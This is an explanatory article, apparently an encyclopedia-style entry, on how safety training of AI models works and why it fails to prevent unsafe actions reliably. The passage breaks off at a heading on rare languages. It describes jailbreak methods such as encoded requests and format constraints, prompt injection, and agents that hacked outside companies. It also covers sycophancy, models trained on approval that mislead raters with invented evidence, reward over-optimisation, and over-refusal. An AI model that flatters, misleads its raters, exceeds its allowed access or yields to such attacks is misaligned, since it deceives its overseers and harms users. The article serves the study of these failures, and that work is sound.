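# Safety training for general-purpose AI: what it has achieved and why it does not reliably prevent unsafe actions

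## What safety training is and what reliable prevention would require

Safety training is any training meant to make an AI model less likely to cause harm. Developers apply it mainly to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. The same models power AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to act over many steps. Developers use safety training to get a model to decline requests for help with serious crimes, give true answers and stay within its instructions.

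This training has made harmful behaviour less common but has not eliminated it. The source usually cited for this is the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. About a hundred experts contribute to each full edition, including an advisory panel with nominees from some 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union.

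### How developers make a model, and where safety training enters

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, determine what the network produces from a given input. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It runs examples through the network, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

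Developers first gather text, code and images from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. They then pre-train a language model on this data to predict text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad general knowledge (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). A base model continues whatever text it receives. Its training data includes both chemistry textbooks and online abuse, and training it to predict the next words does not favour harmless continuations over harmful ones.

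Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a much smaller dataset or on a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most safety training happens at this stage, mixed in with the training that makes the model useful. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

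Developers then build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that added a chat interface, web access and content filters to the model GPT-4o. Filters and monitors also protect users, but they are not safety training because they do not change the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* update of November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as defence in depth. Training is the first layer, followed by filters, monitoring after release and, finally, society's own capacity to absorb harm. A system can therefore withstand an attack that its model alone would not have refused.

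Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until its answers look right on the examples tried, and behaviour on all other inputs depends on how well that training generalises. It does not insert a rule against helping criminals that an inspector could later read and check. A model can learn to decline a question and still contain the answer. Bengio points out that the human guidance in fine-tuning is tiny compared with the trillions of data points in pre-training, and may for that reason fail to remove harmful knowledge fully.

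### Malfunction and misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, as when someone asks a chatbot to help with a fraud or a weapon. A malfunction is harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, a chatbot may give false medical advice or direct a voter to a polling station that does not exist. Agents can malfunction on a larger scale. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Prompt injection, in which a stranger hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, counts as misuse even though the agent's user is innocent, because the stranger intends harm.

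Bengio uses a scale of three terms for how well a system avoids both. A system's behaviour is safe if it avoids such harms. The system is robust if it behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, and adversarially robust if it does so even when somebody is trying to make it do harm. One weakness can count against a model on either of the last two. For example, researchers have found that chatbots take harmful actions more often in languages that are scarce in their training data. This is a lack of robustness when a user simply speaks such a language. It is also a lack of adversarial robustness, because an attacker can choose the language for its weaker refusals.

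### The finding from 2024 to 2026

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, found that existing methods "have not reliably prevented even overtly harmful" outputs from AI systems in actual use. The first full edition, published in January 2025, went beyond this record to what the methods could do, stating that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions". Its executive summary uses "outputs" instead of "actions", so the choice of noun probably means little. Both editions described the effort an attacker needed as "low to moderate".

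In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the success rate of prompt injection attacks, as measured by developers, had been falling slightly, but that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

In the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that developers still "cannot fully prevent" AI systems from taking "even well-known and overtly harmful actions", such as giving instructions for committing crimes. This is literally a weaker claim than the earlier one, which used "reliably" instead of "fully". A safeguard that failed once in a billion tries would be reliable, but it would not fully prevent the behaviour. However, they still used "reliably" in the summary of the same chapter, where they wrote that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts",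 so the change seems to be more a matter of phrasing than a retreat from the earlier claim.

The change in scope is more substantial. The January 2025 sentence introduced a chapter on training, while its successor introduces a chapter on all technical safeguards, including filters and monitors. The newer sentence therefore covers the combined layers as well as training alone. Bengio and colleagues also credit developers with making attacks harder to carry out, but describe improvement in worst-case robustness as slow. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, so their assessment does not cover the models of late 2026.

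Bengio has since made a broader statement as co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" the absence of catastrophic harm as AI grows more capable, whether the AI causes that harm by itself (malfunction) or people with bad intentions use it to do so (misuse). This standard differs from reliable prevention of unsafe actions, because a guarantee is stricter than reliability and a model could fail to refuse many ordinary criminal requests without causing a catastrophe.

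### Why "overtly" matters

An overtly unsafe action is one that nearly everyone would consider harmful and that would count as harmful under the developer's own rules. For many requests, the right response is less clear. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who asks what to say in a family argument about euthanasia for a comatose uncle, where people disagree about what a good answer would be. They also cite a question about the weak points of national defences against biological attack, which a health official and an attacker might ask in the same words. A third user asks whether a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of falls should take a blood thinner, and even an experienced doctor would need time to judge the reply. When a model handles such requests badly, the cause may be a conflict of values, missing context or the difficulty of checking the answer.

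When a model explains how to commit a serious crime, the cause is a failure of training technique, not uncertainty about the right behaviour. The developer knows what the model should have done, has usually written it into a policy, and can produce as many training examples of the right response as it likes. If training does not reliably produce the right behaviour in these cases, there is little reason to expect it to do better where the right behaviour is disputed.

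Some successful attacks are less clear failures, because the attacker splits a harmful task into small questions that are each harmless alone. No single answer is overtly unsafe, and a model that refused all such questions would be useless to mechanics and chemists. These attacks are weaker evidence for the finding than attacks in which the model openly produces forbidden material.

### What "reliably" would have to mean

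The finding does not include a numerical threshold for reliability. Bengio mentions that some nuclear regulators do set one, requiring operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. By analogy, a method reliably prevents a behaviour if it keeps the chance of that behaviour below a stated limit, over a stated range of inputs and a stated number of attempts, while the model still does its ordinary work. The last condition is needed because a model that declined every request would meet the others. Developers who push too hard for prevention get over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests.

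A model's measured reliability depends on which inputs are counted. Let f(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves on input x. Average-case reliability concerns the mean of f(x) over the inputs people ordinarily send, while worst-case reliability concerns its largest value over all the inputs anyone could send. An input that no ordinary user would type adds nothing to the average, but it can determine the worst case by itself. The average is the right measure for most malfunctions, because nobody is searching for inputs that cause them. Misuse requires a measure close to the worst case, because attackers look for inputs where f(x) is high.

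Testing can estimate how often a model fails on ordinary inputs. If a tester draws these inputs at random and sees no failure in n independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Random sampling can't establish how a model behaves in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible inputs of just twenty fragments, and the dangerous ones may be a tiny share of them. Mathematical proof would avoid the need to sample, but as of early 2026 it did not extend to large models. Average-case and worst-case reliability can also conflict, and Bengio notes that developers may leave out training that improves worst-case behaviour if it harms average performance.

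Repetition widens the gap between a good average and real security. Suppose that each attempt to obtain a forbidden answer succeeds with probability p. The model withstands one attempt with probability 1 − p and withstands k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to about one in 10,000 per attempt. By the same formula, an attack that succeeds half the time within ten attempts has a success rate of about 7% per attempt, so a developer could advertise the same model as resisting 93% of attacks. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

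The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays constant. Real attempts may not meet these assumptions, so the formula can overstate or understate the chance of success. If 1% of all phrasings of a request always work and the rest never do, someone who picks one phrasing at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while someone who picks a new phrasing at random each time has the 63% chance the formula gives. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better still, because p rises over the attempts. Once one person has found a phrasing that works, others can copy it and succeed on the first try.

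### The kinds of safety training

Developers combine several methods. Some change which answers a model tends to give, and others change what it is able to give.

- Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to imitate sample answers, including sample refusals.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that human raters prefer, usually by way of a reward model, which learns to predict their ratings.
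- Training on written rules hands much of the rating to an AI model, which judges answers against a set of principles.
- Adversarial training collects attacks that work against a model and trains the model to withstand them.
- Data filtering takes dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less opportunity to learn it.
- Unlearning tries to remove a particular capability or body of knowledge after the model has acquired it.
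- Tamper-resistant training aims to keep an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change, from losing its safe behaviour when somebody trains it further.
- Training for truthfulness rewards a model for accurate answers and for a correct estimate of its own competence.

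## Rewarding safe answers with ratings and written rules

People can usually say which of two answers is better, even though no one has a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these judgements to build a score for answers, then trains the model to raise it. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train language models to summarise text. In 2022 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic each described how to apply it to a general assistant, and most later safety training builds on their methods.

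### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting model that already tended to follow instructions.

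The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons.

From these comparisons the team trained a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer has been replaced, so that it produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y instead of predicting the next word. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents as a simple and widely used choice. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b as

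P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the pairwise loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

averaged over all pairs, where a is the answer that the rater chose. If the chosen answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the weights to raise its score relative to the other. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own sample answers scored zero on average.

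The resulting signal is noisy. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on and 70% of those made by other raters. The small gap suggests that the models had learned something more general than the preferences of particular raters.

### Optimising the model against the score

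In the last stage, the reward model supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation changes the weights in small steps. The quantity it maximises is

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(t)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The first average is over the prompts and the model's own answers, and the second is over passages t from the pre-training data.

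The term r(x, y) is the reward. The term with β is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was in the starting model, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β. The average of this logarithm over answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so without the penalty the model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The term with γ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because the rest of the procedure had lowered GPT-3's performance on several public language tests.

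Without the γ term, the best possible model gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Ideal training therefore reweights the starting model's answers without reducing any answer's probability to zero. If the starting model is equally likely to refuse a criminal request or comply with it, refusal scores two points higher, and β is 0.5, the model still complies about 1.8% of the time after ideal training.

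A smaller β would make this remainder negligible. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The more serious limit is that the objective averages over the training prompts, so rare kinds of request barely affect it and missing ones do not affect it at all. Bai and colleagues saw "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward but kept it for simplicity. They expected that heavier penalties for bad behaviour might do more to improve the worst outputs.

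### What the 2022 experiments achieved

Ouyang and colleagues called their trained models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The final training run took less than 2% of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3.

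The gains in safety were smaller. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had asked contractors to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, so the training did not yet teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They wrote that its tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

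Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, using two sets of comparisons. In one, paid crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two, and the team treated the rejected answer as the better one. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the most obliging answer to a harmful request is usually the most harmful. A reward model trained on both sets handled both kinds of request, and the assistant trained with it was much harder to provoke than one trained for helpfulness alone. For the larger models, this training did not lower performance on standard tests and often improved it.

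Two problems from this experiment came back in later work, and one was over-refusal. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the data. A bare refusal is easy to learn and scores well when the request is harmful. The best response is for the model to explain its objection and try to talk the user out of the plan, but the crowdworkers' conversations rarely contained such responses because they had always picked the more harmful answer.

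The other was over-optimisation, in which the score continues to rise after the answers have stopped improving. To measure it, the team split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained an assistant against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores because the assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Over-optimisation was less severe with larger reward models, and when the team collected new comparisons every week from the latest assistant.

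### Written principles in place of raters

Tens of thousands of ratings are expensive, and nobody can read them and tell what behaviour they reward overall. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human ratings for harmlessness with 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". They still used human ratings for helpfulness.

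The method has two stages. In the first, developers give a model trained only to be helpful a prompt meant to draw out harmful content, and it usually complies. They then instruct the same model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. They repeat this up to four times per prompt and fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers. Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, most of which another model had generated. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

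The second stage works like training on human feedback, except that an AI model rates the answers. The model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the better answer according to that principle. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become training data for the reward model. The number of principles made no clear difference to how harmless the rewritten answers were, but using a different principle for each comparison made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout.

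Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, at a given level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive, and explained its objections instead of saying that it could not answer. Some of this advantage came from how the team ran the comparison. They told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the other assistant was trained on earlier ratings from crowdworkers who had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. The experiment shows that AI ratings can replace human ratings of harmlessness, but it is weaker evidence that they are better.

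AI ratings did not prevent over-optimisation either. With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Written rules make this kind of correction easier, because a developer can change a sentence and generate new ratings without hiring anyone.

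### Training a model to reason from the rules

In Constitutional AI, only the rating model works from the principles when comparing answers. The assistant receives the resulting rewards and has to learn the pattern behind them. By late 2024 OpenAI had models that write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This made possible the method introduced in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason explicitly from them before it answers.

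*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a later OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), explains how the fine-tuning stage works. The developers add the relevant rules to a prompt, with an instruction to consult them, and record the reasoning and answer that a model produces. A second model, which also has the rules, discards the examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so it has to recall the relevant rules. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, explains that in the reinforcement stage that follows, a judge model scores the answers against the written rules, and this score is the reward.

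OpenAI used the method for its reasoning models o1 and o3, and has since applied it to covert actions by AI agents, which are classed as malfunctions. Its advantage over plain refusal training is that one rule can cover many requests that no example anticipated, provided that the model recalls the rule and recognises that it applies. Recognising that a rule applies is harder than recalling it, as Yuan and colleagues found with o3. They gave it two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 treated it as one, answering in full without considering the rules on weapons in its reasoning. The second was slightly more suggestive of harm, and o3 recalled the rule and refused.

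In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models to list the harms an answer might cause, analyse the consequences and set limits for themselves before writing the answer. Other AI models graded the answers to harmful requests about medicine, law and finance on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. An 8-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family averaged 3.12 without extra training. Ordinary safety fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning lowered this to 1.62, and the version that listed harms first lowered it to 1.22. Reasoning about harms therefore helped, but ordinary training alone achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement.

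The same models took no harmful action in simulations that tempted them to betray an employer, across five runs of 100 trials each. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3% when a run of 100 trials shows no harmful action.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

The mistake o3 made with the pyrotechnic question follows from what refusal training rewards. The model learns to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable, and then to comply fully or refuse outright. Many requests in biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and their wording does not reveal which the user intends. Yuan and colleagues proposed judging the answer rather than the request, and OpenAI used their method, called safe-completions, to train GPT-5 in 2025.

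The fine-tuning stage follows deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose among three responses. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. The larger change is in the reinforcement stage, where two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. One score, s, measures safety. It is 1 if the answer complies fully with the rules, 0 for a serious or definite violation, and somewhere between for a borderline one. The other, h, measures helpfulness, and an answer can earn it either by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear reason for declining. The reward is the product

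r = h × s

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question in chemistry. With invented scores, four possible answers might earn the following rewards.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same explanation plus one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

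Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. If the developers had added the scores, the full instructions would have earned 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. Multiplying also discourages over-refusal, because a bare refusal earns much less than a safe and useful answer when one exists.

It can still favor mild violations. If the borderline detail raised helpfulness to 0.8 instead of 0.7, the last answer would receive a reward of 0.64, more than the fully safe one. The reward also depends on an accurate safety score. If the reward model scored the full instructions as safe 70% of the time, they would receive an average reward of 0.7, more than anything else in the table.

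To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the safety training. They also compared two released models, o3, trained on refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained on safe-completions. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an AI model graded four answers to each prompt.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on malicious prompts, where the user stated or strongly implied bad intent, but declined slightly on those about illegal activity. The gains were larger between the released models. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is a better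 guide to the method's effect.

Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gave a bare refusal one point, a refusal with safety information two, and a concrete safe alternative three, so the model had mostly learned to refuse more informatively.

The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

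Human reviewers, who applied their own standards without seeing OpenAI's rules, broadly confirmed the AI grader's results. They judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour and rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the figures were 90% for safe-completions and 87% for refusals. The better model in each comparison still gave answers that reviewers considered unsafe or borderline unsafe about one time in ten. The prompts were chosen for being sensitive, so ordinary users would see far fewer such answers, but one in ten is far too high for reliable prevention.

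### Moving safety into earlier training

All these methods act on a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Some researchers have begun to introduce safety earlier, by putting safety data into pre-training or adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI soon afterwards. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed a separate stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. They argue that a safe answer draws on the same abilities as any good answer, because the model has to work out what the user wants, apply relevant knowledge and foresee consequences. For instance, someone who knows how account recovery works also knows what an attempt to steal an account looks like.

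The researchers began with about 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary. For each one, the base model wrote a structured document setting out the goal, relevant knowledge, possible consequences and best way to respond. It then wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer. A larger model filtered out poor examples, and the researchers trained the base model further on the rest by having it predict text, as in pre-training.

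Zhao and colleagues tested the results on seven public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, using at most 300 prompts from each. The average attack success rate fell for Qwen3 base models of three sizes, while average scores on general tests rose.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8 | 58.6 |
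| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3 | 77.1 |

General scores rose partly because base models have had no practice in answering questions, so almost any training on answers would help them. The more informative result came when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on general data with no safety examples. Models with the extra stage kept most of their safety and withstood more attacks than models whose developers had put safety data into pre-training. The models were small and the test prompts were fixed in advance, so the tests provide little evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who adapts to each refusal. The results still suggest that the timing of safety training matters as well as its amount.

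### When approval and benefit come apart

At every stage, the reward has to come from someone's judgement of what is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: what the developer wants, such as a correct answer; what a rater with limited time approves of; and the score used in training, usually a reward model's prediction of the rater's approval. The second and third are each an imperfect stand-in for the one before. Training directly optimizes only the score, and the other two may not rise with it.

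Raters approve flawed answers more readily when these are assertive, long or flattering, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. The 2022 experiments showed early signs of this. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged at length on simple questions because they had asked contractors to reward humility. The reward model of Bai and colleagues scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections well above an honest admission of ignorance.

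The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and the model praises its "haunting atmosphere" without mentioning that the poem has the wrong number of syllables. Flattery about a poem is mostly harmless, but the same habit can confirm a mistaken belief about an illness or encourage a reckless plan.

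In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The case shows that rewarding a model for approval can make it behave worse, even when the approval comes from the people it is supposed to benefit.

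### Raters who approve wrong answers

A sycophantic answer is easy to recognise once someone looks for it. Wen and colleagues asked whether training on approval could also make errors harder to find. Earlier studies had deliberately produced misleading models by instructing them to deceive or rewarding them for it. Wen and colleagues instead used ordinary training to see whether models would become misleading without such deliberate steps.

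The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model with 7 billion weights read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote short programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

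The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers to questions and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Each group judged responses that the models gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes per response and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements.

In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness barely changed. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

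| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so neither group had become careless. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and backed by plausible quotations or invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow. Its faulty programs passed the few tests that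 raters wrote, even when they failed more of the full test suite than the original model's programs had.

The raters' task may have been too hard to begin with. The passages averaged about 5,000 word fragments, more than most people can read in three minutes, and the raters' judgements were not much better than guesses even before the models were trained. The models were also small by the standards of 2024. But real raters are often rushed too, and a rater who judges the work of a far more capable model may be in a similar position however much time is available. The reward also seems to be the cause because, when Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

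### Attempts to repair the signal

That result suggests the simplest remedy, which is to reward correctness directly wherever a program can check it. This works for mathematics and for code with thorough tests, but not for medical advice or a summary of a long report. A weak test is also a flawed proxy, like the two simple tests in the programming experiment.

Developers can also give raters better tools. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to criticize code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, but the model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for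 opposite answers to a reading question before human judges who could not see the whole passage. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

These are substantial gains, but neither experiment shows what happens when a model trains for a long time against raters who have such help. Wen and colleagues point out that most work on assisted rating has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. They also tried to detect these errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. This method had spotted faulty programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on their own model. Techniques that catch deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made persuasive.

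In the November 2025 update, Bengio reported further work on detecting and correcting for misleading patterns in human feedback. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still considered the reliability of AI-assisted evaluation limited, and noted that the public does not know how much developers use it to train their most advanced models.

Better raters would help most with false and flattering answers, where the error is hard to see. Raters can already recognise overtly unsafe answers without a critic or a debate, so improving raters would help less with those. Models give overtly unsafe answers mainly in response to requests that training did not include.

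## Why models trained to refuse still comply with some harmful requests

Safety training has to work on requests it did not include. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why it often fails to do so. One is competing objectives, where a request brings safety into conflict with other things that training rewards, such as helpfulness. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover.

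Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a request it has learned to refuse. They tested about 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, two of the most capable models of spring 2023.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues point out that the InstructGPT objective's penalty for drifting from the starting model and its bonus for predicting ordinary text compete with safety, even during safety training. Training also penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions.

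Some attacks exploit the conflict by adding instructions about the form of the answer that look innocent but that the model can't follow if it refuses. The model follows them because training has rewarded it for following instructions. Once it has begun to comply, pre-training makes a sudden switch to a refusal unlikely, because such a switch would be unusual in ordinary text.

To test whether the conflict mattered, and not just the odd wording, the researchers compared two such attacks with altered versions that removed the conflict. They used 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own safety tests. Without an attack, GPT-4 gave a relevant answer to one request. With the first attack it answered seven, and with the altered version two. With the second attack it answered eight, and with the altered version none. These numbers are small, but both attacks obtained fewer answers once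 the conflict was removed.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve this problem, because it comes from the training objective rather than from a lack of data or computing power. Later rewards, such as the one in OpenAI's safe-completions method, have reduced part of the conflict, but they do not affect what the model learned in pre-training about how text usually continues.

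### Mismatched generalisation

Safety training uses far less varied data than pre-training, so a model can learn to read inputs in a form for which its training included no examples of refusal.

Wei and colleagues showed this with harmful requests written in a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave a relevant answer to 34% of the requests, compared with 3% when they were in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, mainly because it could not understand them. The more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

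Training against a known type of attack helps. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the test, including some that worked on GPT-4 about half the time or more, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. But for every one of the 32 requests, each model failed against at least one of 28 attacks. On a further 317 requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% of the time on Claude v1.3.

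These experiments support the two explanations but do not prove them. Neither company had published its training data, so Wei and colleagues could only infer from the models' behaviour what safety training had left out.

### Requests in rare languages

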